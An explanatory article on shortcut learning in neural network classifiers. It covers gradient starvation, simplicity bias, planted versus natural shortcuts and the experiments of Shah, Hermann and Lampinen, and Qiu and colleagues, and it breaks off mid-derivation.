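# How correlation strength and cue redundancy shape shortcut learning in planted and natural data

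## What distinguishes a planted shortcut from a natural one?

Shortcut learning is a common failure of neural network classifiers. The network relies on an easy property of the input that goes with the right answer in its training data, and neglects a harder property that would have kept working elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives the standard illustration, a thought experiment in which a network is trained to tell cows from camels. In the training photographs, most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network then misclassifies cows on a sandy beach because it has learned to sort green landscapes from beige ones.

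A cue, or feature, is any property of the input that carries information about the label. In a photo of an animal, the animal is the core feature because it defines the label, and it still predicts the label when the background is a beach. The background is a shortcut. Researchers who study shortcuts often plant one by inserting a cue into the data or by choosing examples so that the cue and label occur together at a known rate. Natural shortcuts come from the world or from how the data was collected, without anyone designing them. Much of the evidence on when models use a shortcut instead of a core feature comes from planted shortcuts.

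### How a network learns from its mistakes

A classifier contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. For each image it computes one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training usually measures error with cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* derives this loss from the maximum-likelihood principle. The loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, 0.7 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. Gradient descent computes which direction to change each weight to lower the average loss, moves all the weights a small step in those directions, and repeats.

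Training examples do not all affect the weights equally. With two classes, let m be the margin, which measures how strongly the output favours the correct label and is negative when the network is wrong. The loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the example's contribution to the weight update is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe this factor as a soft error test, which measures how wrong the prediction is. The factor is 0.5 when the output favours neither label (m = 0), about 0.05 at m = 3, and 0.95 at m = −3.

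If the network learns to use the background early, the images on which the background gives the right answer soon have large margins. Their contribution to the gradient then shrinks for every weight in the network, including weights that might otherwise have learned to detect the animal. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed a theory of it for two competing features.

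Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions and easy cues first, or only those, which is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with white swans and bears. A classifier that uses only colour does well on everything except polar bears. One that uses shape could be right almost every time, but it needs a more complicated boundary between the classes.

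They also objected that "simple" had been left vague, and proposed counting the straight pieces that a boundary needs. Later papers use other measures. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measure simplicity by how much computation gradient-based training needs to learn a function, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) measures it by how compactly the cue can be encoded. These measures may rank the same two cues differently. The source of the bias is also unsettled. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reviews work that finds it in the architecture, before any training, and work that derives it from simplified models of the training process.

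### Four things a designer can set

Someone who plants a cue in a dataset can set properties of the cue that are uncontrolled in natural data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, for instance, adds a colour and a small watermark to images of handwritten digits. Separate noise settings control how well the digit, colour and watermark each predict the label, and the number of different watermark patterns controls how complex the watermark is.

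Predictiveness is how often a cue alone gives the right label. For a shortcut that is present in every example, this is the agreement rate p, the share of examples in which the shortcut indicates the correct label. An example in which it indicates the wrong label is a counterexample.

Coverage is the share of examples in which the cue is present. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) reported both coverage and how often the cue was correct for a dataset in which a program must pick the sentence that completes an argument. The word "not" appeared in only one of the two options in 64% of cases, and in those cases the option with "not" was correct 61% of the time. Choosing that option whenever the cue was present and guessing at random otherwise would score about 57%. Coverage also affects learning. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural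 Networks* analyses a class in which one feature appears in every example and another, equally decisive, appears in only a fraction of them. The network learns the rarer feature more slowly and is not confident about an example that has only that feature.

Redundancy is the degree to which two cues carry the same information about the label. (The word has another use in this literature, for copying one cue several times within an input. That is a way of making the cue easier to extract, so it belongs under the next heading.)

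Availability is how easily a network can extract a cue, regardless of how well the cue predicts the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) control it in two ways. Amplification strengthens a cue by replicating it, stretching its range of values or, in an image, giving it a larger patch of pixels. Nesting puts the cue through nonlinear transformations that the network has to undo. Designers have considerable freedom in setting availability. For example, *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) has a numerical cows-and-camels task in which the background signal is 100 times larger than the animal signal. But availability also depends on the network. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) point out that a model given only greyscale images cannot exploit a correlation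 between colour and label, however strong it is.

### A thousand photographs

Suppose a dataset has 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. In the planted version, grass appears behind 475 of the cows and 25 of the camels, and sand appears behind the rest. The background gives the right label on 950 images, so p is 95%, and the other 50 images are counterexamples. Waterbirds, a widely used dataset, was built the same way, by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) gives its background correlation as 95% in training.

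In the natural version, the backgrounds are unremarkable, but a photographer's watermark appears on 36 of the cows and 4 of the camels. Where the mark appears, it indicates a cow 90% of the time, which is nearly as reliable as the grass, but it appears on only 40 of the 1,000 images. The rule "mark means cow, otherwise camel" therefore gets 36 cows and 496 camels right, or 53.2% of the total.

| | Background (planted) | Watermark (natural) |
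|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 4% |
| Right where present | 95% | 90% |
| Right over all images | 95% | 53.2% |
| Information about the label (the animal carries 1 bit) | 0.71 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Pull left for learning the animal | 19% | 97% |

The last row matters most. Suppose a network first learns to make the best possible use of the background alone, so it gives 95% probability to the class the background indicates. Each of the 950 agreeing images then contributes 0.05 to the gradient and each of the 50 counterexamples contributes 0.95, for a total of 47.5 from each group. For the background weight, the two totals have opposite signs and cancel, so that weight stops changing. For an animal weight, they have the same sign, because the animal is right in both groups, and they add up to 95, down from 500 at the start of training. Learning the background has therefore removed about four-fifths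 of the signal that would have taught the network about cows.

If the grass had predicted the label perfectly, the remainder would have shrunk towards nothing as the network grew more confident. The same sum for the watermark leaves about 487 of the 500, because 960 images have no mark and the network still has to find another way to classify them correctly. Real training is messier, because networks learn cues at the same time and can also memorise the 50 exceptions.

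A cue's availability can also affect whether a model relies on it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that in a linear model with one shortcut and one core feature, the shortcut dominates when its strength times (2p − 1) exceeds the core feature's strength. The factor 2p − 1 is the share of images left after each counterexample cancels one agreeing image. To meet the condition, a background would have to be about 11% stronger than the animal at p = 95%, and more than five times as strong at p = 60%. A cue that appears in only some images is at a further disadvantage, because it contributes nothing where it is absent. Extending the arithmetic to the watermark gives a factor of 0.04 × 0.8, so the mark would need to be about 31 times as strong as the animal to have the same initial influence.

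None of these counts can determine whether two shortcuts are redundant. Suppose one dataset contains both the mark and the grass. If all 40 marks fall on images with grass, a network that already uses the background gains nothing by following the mark. If instead 25 of the marks fall on exactly the cows that stand on sand, and the marked camels are among those on grass, the two cues together classify 97.5% of the images correctly. Each cue has the same coverage and reliability in both cases.

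In principle, even a 95% correlation should be harmless. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) observes that if grass appears with only 80% of the cows, the data are already enough to show that grass is not what "cow" means, because the cow is there every time. The same logic holds at 95%, where the animal fits all 1,000 images and the background fits 950. Whether gradient descent uses that difference is an empirical question, and depends on how much the other 50 images influence training and on what they change in the model.

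### Finding what nobody planted

The watermark is modelled on real ones. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) reports a copyright mark on about 20% of the horse images in Pascal VOC, a standard image collection. An older type of classifier, not a deep network, relied heavily on this mark, and the people who set up the benchmark had not noticed. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a similar case in ImageNet, another large collection, where VGG16, a standard deep network, uses watermarks in Chinese characters to recognise cartons.

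Researchers know the statistics of a planted shortcut because they set them, but they have to find a natural shortcut before they can study it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from 11,225 questions about images that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly, out of 55,911. GPT-4o proposed a misleading cue for 1,717 of them, and human reviewers accepted 194. The team then generated new images with and without each suspected cue, and kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. The coverage and agreement rate of those cues in the models' training data are still unknown, because annotating web-scale training data is impractical. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, built synthetic datasets because datasets like ImageNet don't allow direct control over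 how features relate to labels.

In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual benchmarks are unrepresentative in both predictiveness and coverage. They introduce the term "bias-neutral" for examples that carry no biased cue, like the 960 unmarked photographs. Some datasets are hard to classify as planted or natural. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, blond hair is correlated with being female. Kuang and colleagues count CelebA as real-world data, while Yang and colleagues group it with the contrived cases. Nobody inserted the correlation, so it is better to call it natural, though it is unusually strong.

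### What "suppressed" can mean

Researchers say that an easy cue suppresses the core feature, and they mean at least three things by it.

One possibility is that the network does not use the core feature in its decisions. Shah and colleagues test this by shuffling one cue across the examples, so that it no longer goes with the label, and measuring accuracy again with everything else unchanged. A drop to chance means the network relied entirely on that cue, and no change means it ignored the cue. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut where the network does worst, is a cruder test of the same thing. A network that relied only on the background in the planted example would score 95% on average and zero on cows standing on sand.

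Another possibility is that the core feature is not decodable. To test whether shape, colour or texture can still be recovered from a trained network, Hermann and Lampinen freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its internal activations. They compare the result with that for an untrained network with random weights, from which a surprising amount can already be decoded. They call a feature suppressed if it is less decodable after training than before. In their image experiments, features irrelevant to the task were suppressed but could still be decoded above chance.

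The remaining sense is delay, which Qiu and colleagues measure as the number of passes through the data a network needs before its output matches the core feature almost perfectly on data where the shortcut is uninformative. Unusually, they also measure use and decodability, and their results show why it helps to distinguish the three. In their artificial task, a shortcut with p = 99% delayed learning of the core feature for a long time, but the network eventually learned the feature perfectly. Anyone who had stopped training early would have reported that the network does not use its core feature.

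Studies of planted and natural shortcuts are hard to compare because they often measure different ones of these three quantities. The main question remains whether findings from cues that are perfect, present everywhere and fully redundant with the core feature apply to cues that are none of these. Both settings use the same loss function, and an example's influence on training fades in the same way, which is a reason to expect some findings to carry over. But by the calculation for the thousand photographs, a watermark with 4% coverage should barely slow the learning of cows. The ImageNet watermark does not refute this, because VGG16's use of the mark does not show that it learned any less about cartons. That is harder to establish without a copy of ImageNet that lacks the watermarks.

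## What do networks learn when two cues both predict the label perfectly?

Suppose someone corrects the 50 counterexamples in the planted photographs, so that all 500 cows stand on grass and all 500 camels on sand. The background now predicts the label perfectly, as the animal always did, so a network can reach zero errors using either cue or both. Few natural datasets contain cues this redundant, but the case is worth studying because it rules out one explanation for shortcuts. If a network neglects the animal here, the reason can't be that the animal predicts the label less well than the background does.

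### One cut or several

Shah and colleagues started with data simple enough to draw. In a linear coordinate, one class has values between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1, so a single cut at zero separates them. In a slab coordinate, the classes alternate along the line. With five slabs, one class occupies the middle and both ends and the other occupies the stretches in between, so a classifier needs four cuts to separate them perfectly. With seven slabs, it needs six. These cuts are the straight pieces they count to measure simplicity.

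Each example in their main synthetic dataset is a list of 50 such numbers, one linear and 49 five-slab. Any one of the 50 is enough to classify every example correctly. A companion dataset has one five-slab coordinate and 49 seven-slab coordinates, so the five-slab cue, which was the complex one in the first dataset, is now the simple one. A random rotation then mixes the coordinates, so no input to the network carries the simple cue by itself.

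After training, the team scrambled one kind of cue at a time across the examples. They scored the networks by AUC, which is 1.0 if the output ranks every example of one class above every example of the other, and about 0.5 if the ranking is random. Scrambling the linear coordinate lowered the AUC to 0.5. Scrambling all 49 slab coordinates left it at 1.0, and the networks' outputs barely changed. A network that took even a little evidence from the slabs should have become less confident when they were scrambled.

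Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, even on the dataset where the simple cue needed four cuts. In a network 2,000 units wide, raising the number of slab coordinates from 49 to 249 made no difference. The networks were able to learn the slabs, though. When the linear coordinate was removed, they did so from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy.

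### A digit stacked on a truck

Shah and colleagues also made an image version, stacking a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset on a small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. One class always pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. Four widely used image networks, trained on 50,000 of these images, all reached 100% accuracy. Scrambling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling the vehicles had no effect. The team also computed a single small pattern of pixel changes that makes one of the networks fail when added to any image. The digit pixels accounted for 99.3% of that pattern.

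The digit is a perfect cue here, but the vehicle is only a nearly perfect one, since GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, tells cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when it trains on the vehicles alone. It is also less clear what makes the digit simpler, because nobody has counted the straight pieces in the boundary between cars and trucks. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper in 2020, asked about this, and the reply was that a linear classifier gets 99.9% of the digits right but only 68.9% of the vehicles. That is a good answer, but it means the gap in availability was very large, so the experiment is weak evidence about cues that are closer in availability.

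These tests all measure use, so they leave open whether the vehicle is still decodable from the networks' inner layers.

### Colour before shape, shape before texture

Hermann and Lampinen measured decodability instead, using Trifeature, a dataset they created. Each image shows a single shape, rotated and placed at random, in one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. A pool of 100,000 images covers all thousand combinations. They could make triangles red every time, half the time, or no more often than chance by choosing which images went into the training set.

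Before any training, colour, shape and texture are not equally easy to recover from a network's features. A linear classifier can recover colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early deep image network, while the network's weights are still random. Shape is harder to recover, and texture is harder still. The order is the same in ResNet-50, a later and deeper network.

Both networks then trained on sets of 4,900 images in which two of the cues agreed perfectly and either one gave the label. When the pair was colour and shape, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training and shape much less so. When the pair was shape and texture, shape was more decodable. The cues had ranked in the same order in the untrained networks. In some layers of AlexNet, shape became less decodable than it had been before training when it was paired with colour, as did texture when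 it was paired with shape, even though each cue predicted every training label.

In another set of experiments, one cue always gave the label and a second cue matched the label in 10% to 90% of the images. With ten colours, a 10% match is chance. Suppression of the second cue was roughly constant over most of this range, although Hermann and Lampinen had expected the networks to retain more of the cue as the match improved. The second cue became slightly more decodable than in an untrained network only at 90%.

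Redundancy can explain the flat part, because a second cue adds no information about the label when the network already has a perfect one, whether the second cue matches 10% or 80% of the time. The rise at 90% is harder to explain. It also seems at odds with the earlier experiments, in which networks still favoured colour over shape when shape matched the label 100% of the time. Perhaps networks partly learn a cue so closely tied to the label before they come to rely on the perfect cue, but the experiments don't test this.

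Suppression in Trifeature looks milder than in the slab data. The less favoured cue was fainter but often still partly decodable, whereas the slabs had no measurable effect on the output. Because one team measured decodability and the other measured use, the two results could both be true of the same network. (Both teams also tested easy cues that predict less well than the hard one, which is a separate question.)

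### Why the harder cue gets so little training

The leading explanation is gradient starvation. When both cues predict the label perfectly, learning the easy cue increases every example's margin, which weakens every example's pull on the weights. For the thousand photographs, the total pull starts at 500 and falls to 47 when the margins reach 3, to below 7 when they reach 5, and to below 1 when they reach 7. In the earlier version, counterexamples kept the total from falling below 95, but here there are none.

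A fading pull can't be the whole explanation, though, because it fades for both cues. What matters is how much the network has learned about each cue before that happens. A model with two weights is enough to show this. Let the margin be

m = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the easy and the hard cue in the input, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights on them, both starting at zero. Gradient descent raises w₁ in proportion to s₁ and w₂ in proportion to s₂, and the same shrinking factor multiplies both. The ratio of the weights therefore never changes, and the hard cue's share of the margin is always

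s₂² / (s₁² + s₂²).

If the easy cue is three times as strong as the hard cue, the hard cue supplies a tenth of the margin. When training stops at a margin of 5, where the model is 99.3% confident, the hard cue contributes only 0.5. The model would be 62% confident on an input that contains the hard cue alone. If the easy cue had been missing from the training data, the hard cue would have supplied the full margin of 5 after ten times as much training. With the easy cue present, the gradient nearly vanishes before the hard cue can contribute that much, so its shortfall is close to permanent.

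Cues like the slabs have another disadvantage, which Shah and colleagues analysed in a theorem. Their example has one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and many noise coordinates. In the slab coordinate, one class sits at 0 and the other splits evenly between −1 and 1. Early in training, the examples at −1 and 1 push a slab weight in opposite directions and nearly cancel, while the pushes on a linear weight add up. The theorem shows that a network with one hidden layer soon classifies almost perfectly while its slab weights have hardly moved from their random starting values. The linear weights are larger than the slab weights by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates.

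The proof uses hinge loss instead of cross-entropy. With hinge loss, an example has full weight in the gradient until its margin reaches 1, and then has none. The proof follows training almost to that point. Starvation is more abrupt under hinge loss, because learning the linear coordinate uses up the gradient before the network has properly started learning the slab.

### A head start from frequency

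A cue can also gain an advantage by appearing more often. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* quantifies this advantage for a class in which every example contains feature A and only a fraction λ also contain an equally decisive feature B.

An example with both features trains both of them. An example with only A trains A alone, and it pulls at least as hard, because its margin has just one feature behind it. Adding up the updates shows that, under mild assumptions about the starting weights, B's contribution to the margin can never exceed λ times A's. This puts a ceiling on how confident the network can be about an input that contains only B:

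| Share of the class that contains B | Ceiling when the network is 99% confident about A | Ceiling when it is 99.99% confident about A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 51% | 52% |

A confidence of 50% is no better than a coin toss, so a network can be nearly certain of the label when A is present and still have learned almost nothing about an equally predictive feature that appears in 1% of the class. Longer training raises the limit, as the last column shows, but the margin grows only about as fast as the logarithm of training time, so each further gain takes much more training than the last.

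The same researchers tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs. They brightened every dog and darkened every cat, which left everything else that distinguishes the two animals in the images, and trained a standard deep network on the result. The network classified altered test images perfectly but scored 43.2% on the unaltered test photographs, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers attribute this to frequency, since brightness is in every picture and details such as whiskers are in far fewer. Frequency may be part of the explanation, but overall brightness is also one of the easiest things to extract from an image, and the experiment has no condition that separates frequency from availability. The experiment does show that a planted cue can be strong enough to leave a network useless on ordinary photographs, even though the network trained on pictures of the right animals.

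### Two features and a small gap

*Gradient Starvation* defines this idea formally. Let s₁ be the strength of feature 1, and let z₂ be the trained network's response to feature 2, meaning how much feature 2 contributes to the network's outputs. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers z₂, that is, if dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0. The model with two weights behaves this way, since raising s₁ lowers the hard cue's share of the margin.

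The paper's main theorem shows that when two overlapping features differ in strength, the stronger one suppresses learning of the weaker one in a network trained on two classes with cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights. The proof assumes a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its weights. It also defines features by a matrix decomposition of how the outputs depend on the weights, so they need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as colour or shape.

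The proof's most important assumption here is that each feature belongs mainly to its own group of examples and overlaps only slightly with the other group. The theorem therefore shows that starvation can begin with very little overlap, though the effect may then be tiny. It doesn't directly cover two perfect cues, which overlap completely because they share every example. In the paper's numerical check, which uses a much larger overlap, the response to the weaker feature still falls as the stronger one's strength rises from 2 to 6.

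In a two-dimensional example, a network with 500 hidden units has to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. When no straight line divides the clouds, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both the horizontal and the vertical position. When a slight shift opens a gap of 0.1 between the clouds, a straight line can divide them, and the network learns a boundary that uses only the horizontal position and passes very close to the points. The vertical position is about as informative as before, but the simpler horizontal rule now classifies every point correctly.

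A penalty on large outputs, which the paper calls spectral decoupling, restored the curve. Longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture, and standard aids such as weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation did not. The penalty discourages the network from becoming ever more confident based on the first feature, so the examples continue to influence training. This result is better evidence for the mechanism than the theorem is, because the network learns the second feature when the penalty acts on the quantity that the explanation identifies as the cause.

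### When neglecting a cue does harm

*Gradient Starvation* discusses a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that studies the book can learn to play chess or to follow the arrows, and either strategy gives zero error on every page. People consider chess the obvious lesson because of knowledge that isn't in the book.

For the stacked images, even that outside knowledge is missing. The two classes could be "zero" and "one" or "car" and "truck". The trained networks failed when the digits were noise and did perfectly when the vehicles were noise. Networks that had learned only the vehicles would have done the reverse. Calling the vehicle the core feature means deciding which of those tests matters, and the training images provide no basis for that decision. Reweighting the training images can't help either, because the two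 cues agree on every image.

The harm therefore depends on the data the network is later used on. If the easy cue stays reliable, failing to learn the other one does not reduce accuracy. It may even help, because a network that learns fewer features has fewer ways to overfit. *Gradient Starvation* and the earlier paper both suggest this as one reason networks generalise as well as they do. But if the easy cue stops predicting the label, the network's accuracy can fall from perfect to chance.

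Learning both cues could help even without knowing which is right. A network that used both could lower its confidence when they conflict, as in a picture of the digit 1 above a car. Shah and colleagues found that their networks remained just as confident when the complex cues contradicted the simple one. They also point out that a boundary based on all the cues would lie further from the examples, so small changes to the input would be less likely to flip the answer. But these benefits also appear only on inputs that differ from the training data.

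### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS conditionally accepted the slab paper by Shah and colleagues. The meta-review, which summarizes the reviews and gives the decision, called the findings surprising and the writing "overly bold". It required the paper to acknowledge that for any learning bias, someone can construct a task on which that bias hurts. One of the four reviewers had connected this point to the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that no learning method is best on every task.

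This is a serious objection to the claim that simplicity bias harms networks in practice, because the researchers designed the tasks where the harm occurred. It is a weaker objection to the finding about what the networks learned. The no-free-lunch theorems don't predict that a network will ignore 49 perfect cues in favour of one, or how completely. After the researchers defended their datasets as realistic, the reviewer who raised the objection increased the paper's score by one but did not find the defence decisive.

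The meta-reviewer also noted the lack of evidence of harm on natural images, and that it was unclear whether a "feature" of a natural image would be a pixel, a patch or the output of a filter. The published paper did not fill this gap. It states that its results hold "in the context of the proposed datasets" and presents the wider claims as conjecture. But the main text still includes a section linking simplicity bias to poor robustness in general, which the meta-reviewer had wanted in the discussion as explicit speculation.

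The meta-reviewer also objected that the experiments set one simple cue against 49 or more complex ones, and asked what would happen with one of each. The theorem can't answer that because, according to the meta-review, its proof requires more than e^6400 coordinates (a number with about 2,780 digits), even with an unrealistically large step size. The published theorem states this requirement only indirectly, through a condition that ties the step size to the number of coordinates.

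Experiments in the published appendix show that an imbalance in the number of cues can't explain the effect. With just two coordinates, one linear and one seven-slab, the AUC was 0.51 after scrambling the linear coordinate and 1.00 after scrambling the slab. Tests with five and ten coordinates gave the same pattern. The stacked images also pair one digit with one vehicle, and Trifeature pairs single cues, so neither has this imbalance.

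The reviewers also questioned whether the training method was solely responsible, since the architecture, loss function and starting weights might also contribute. Multiplying the random starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 10 had no effect, but starting from weights that already encoded the slabs did. The researchers blended a random network with one trained on slabs, then continued training with the linear coordinate present. When the slab-trained network made up half the blend or less, the final network used only the linear coordinate. When it made up more than half, the final network still relied partly on the slabs, though even a fully slab-trained network began to use the linear coordinate as well. This fits the starvation account, in which a cue that already secures a large margin leaves little gradient for learning another.

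*Unraveling the Complexities of Simplicity Bias* (Gong and Fu, 2023) compared ways of reducing the bias. Adding training data or informative dimensions helped less than balancing the clusters in the data, distorting the simple cue or searching for good starting weights. These results agree with the appendix that the number of complex cues matters little and that the starting weights can matter a good deal. They make the effect look less inevitable than the original experiments suggested, but they don't show how often the conditions for it occur in natural data.

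*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds on findings that trace the bias to ReLU, the function that most of these networks apply to the output of each hidden unit. The paper identifies several tasks that the bias suits poorly and reports that learning a replacement for ReLU improves performance on them. If the bias does come from ReLU, the extreme results with slabs are partly due to the common choice of that function.

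The hardest question to settle has been whether these results apply to natural data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023), whose team included two of the researchers behind the slab experiments, acknowledges that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic images because the field had no general and rigorous definition of a feature. The paper provides one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness* (2024) proposes, with supporting experiments, that the shortcuts in many datasets are simple features that still predict the label. That would make the slab experiments relevant to those datasets, although a shortcut can be simple and predictive without being close to perfectly redundant with the core feature. In 2025, Chang and Wang wrote in *A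 Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* that many studies of the bias still relied on simple models or synthetic tasks, and that little was known about its relevance to different kinds of image classification.

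## What changes when the easy cue fails on a few training examples?

With the 50 counterexamples back among the thousand photographs, the background predicts the right label for only 95% of them. A network that uses the background alone keeps making mistakes, and training keeps adjusting its weights in response.

The effect is easiest to analyse with an unlimited supply of photographs, which most of the theory assumes. The network then sees each photograph only once, so it can't lower its loss by memorising the exceptions, as networks trained on a finite dataset can.

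Here p always means the agreement rate, but notation differs between papers. Qiu and colleagues write λ for this rate. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, write λ for the share of counterexamples, which is 1 − p in the notation used here, and use p for the number of neurons. A dataset with 10% counterexamples therefore has λ = 0.9 in the first paper and λ = 0.1 in the second.

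### How much pull is left

The earlier sum for the thousand photographs extends to any agreement rate. Suppose a network has learned the background alone, with a margin of m on images where the background is right and −m on the others. The agreeing images push m up with a total strength of p/(1 + e^m), and the counterexamples push it down with a total strength of (1 − p)/(1 + e^(−m)). These are equal when

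m = log(p/(1 − p)).

This quantity is the log-odds of the shortcut. It is 2.9 at p = 95%, which corresponds to the 95% confidence in the earlier sum.

At that point, each agreeing image pulls on the animal weights with strength 1 − p, and each counterexample with strength p. Multiplying by how common each group is gives p(1 − p) for both, or 2p(1 − p) in total, compared with 1/2 at the start of training. The share of the normal gradient that remains for the core feature is therefore

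4p(1 − p).

| Agreement rate p | Log-odds of the shortcut | Share of gradient left for the core feature | Time needed for the same progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1× |
| 80% | 1.4 | 0.64 | 1.6× |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0.19 | 5.3× |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.04 | 25× |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.004 | 250× |
| 100% | unlimited | 0 | never |

The counterexamples supply half of the remaining gradient, however rare they are. Qiu and colleagues also prove that this gradient points in the same direction as it would if background and animal were independent. In effect, the network trains on unbiased photographs with a smaller learning rate, so having fewer counterexamples slows the learning of the core feature but does not misdirect it. Gradient starvation can shrink this gradient without limit only when p = 100%.

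The formula describes one moment in training. It assumes that one part of the network has fully learned the shortcut and responds to nothing else, while the rest still outputs roughly zero. Qiu and colleagues give separate arguments for the stages before and after that moment, and leave a proof covering all of training to future work.

The earlier stage depends on how hard each cue is to learn. In a calculation for one family of cues, the shortcut's gradient at the very start of training is proportional to p − 1/2 and the core feature's to 1/2. Each gradient also includes a factor that shrinks rapidly as the cue becomes more complex. A shortcut that is much simpler than the core feature therefore gets the larger initial gradient even at a moderate p, while one that is nearly as complex needs a higher p.

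### Strings of plus and minus one

Qiu and colleagues run their experiments on strings of +1s and −1s. One set of positions determines the core feature, a separate set determines the shortcut, and the remaining entries are noise. They draw each string so that the core feature and the shortcut agree with probability p and disagree otherwise.

The researchers compute the cues in two ways. A parity is the product of its entries, so flipping any entry flips the answer, and knowing all but one of them doesn't help predict it. A staircase adds up products of increasing length, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, and takes the sign of the sum. A network can learn a staircase one term at a time, and each term makes the next easier to learn. Parities are much harder to learn than staircases over the same number of entries. The researchers consider staircases closer to real data, where performance also tends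 to improve in steps during training.

Their standard network has one hidden layer of 100 neurons. They train it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small random batch, here 64 fresh strings. They check the network after every 10,000 strings and count the core feature as learned once the correlation reaches 0.95, equivalent to 97.5% correct answers.

The learning time hardly changes until p reaches about 80%, then rises steeply. For parities, learning becomes much slower above 90%. Even at 99%, the network eventually learns the core feature perfectly.

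Qiu and colleagues describe this as a threshold and suggest two causes. One is that the shortcut's initial gradient exceeds the core feature's only above a certain p. The other is that a shortcut is harder for gradient descent to undo when it agrees with the label more often. Both may contribute, but the slowdown formula alone produces much of the shape. The factor 1/(4p(1 − p)) is 1.6 at p = 80%, 2.8 at 90% and 25 at 99%. A smooth curve like that looks like a threshold on a bar chart, so the results don't require the training process to change in kind at some value of p.

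Simpler shortcuts generally cause longer delays. This also fits the formula, because a network that learns the shortcut sooner spends more of its training with the reduced gradient. More surprisingly, a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature still slows learning noticeably. Shortcuts can therefore do harm even when they are less trivial than the digits and brightness changes in the image experiments.

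The formula does not accurately predict every run, because learning times vary a lot between repeated runs when p is high and the shortcut is also a complex parity. Staircases give much more consistent results.

### Separate neurons

Qiu and colleagues tracked the weights of individual neurons and found that different neurons learn the two cues. At p = 90%, some neurons develop large weights on the shortcut's positions early in training and keep them. The neurons that later learn the core feature are ones that did not develop these large weights early on. A four-layer network shows the same division, and core neurons in one layer rely mainly on core neurons in the previous layer.

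The theory offers a reason why the early neurons don't switch to the core feature. If each of a neuron's shortcut weights is larger than the sum of all its core weights, the gradient on those core weights is zero under the paper's simplifying assumptions. Other neurons then have to learn the core feature, and a small network may not have enough of them left. In that case, the shortcut could permanently prevent the network from learning the core feature, even with unlimited data.

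Image networks show a similar separation when the researchers retrain only the last layer to detect one cue or the other. On Waterbirds, this picks out 135 neurons for the bird and 72 for the background, with only six in both sets.

Even when separate neurons encode the shortcut and the core feature, a network may learn both at once. It does so in the staircase task, whereas in the parity task it relies almost wholly on the shortcut before it begins to learn the core feature. The timing matters for Just Train Twice, a popular remedy that trains a network briefly, assumes that the examples it gets wrong are the counterexamples, and gives those examples more weight in a second round of training. The method needs a period in which the network has learned the shortcut and little else. On a difficult staircase task, Qiu and colleagues compared the flagged examples with the true counterexamples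 by dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. The score stayed below 0.5 at every stopping point. They argue that the method looked better on standard benchmarks because the shortcuts in those benchmarks are much easier to learn than the core features.

### Why the shortcut stays

Qiu and colleagues found that at high p, the shortcut remained decodable, and the weights behind it stayed large, long after the network had learned the core feature, which is always right. Penalising large weights didn't remove the shortcut. But at p = 60%, it faded as the core feature grew.

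Their explanation uses a simplified network in which the core feature adds c to every margin, while the shortcut adds s on agreeing examples and subtracts s on counterexamples. The average loss is

p log(1 + e^(−(c + s))) + (1 − p) log(1 + e^(−(c − s))).

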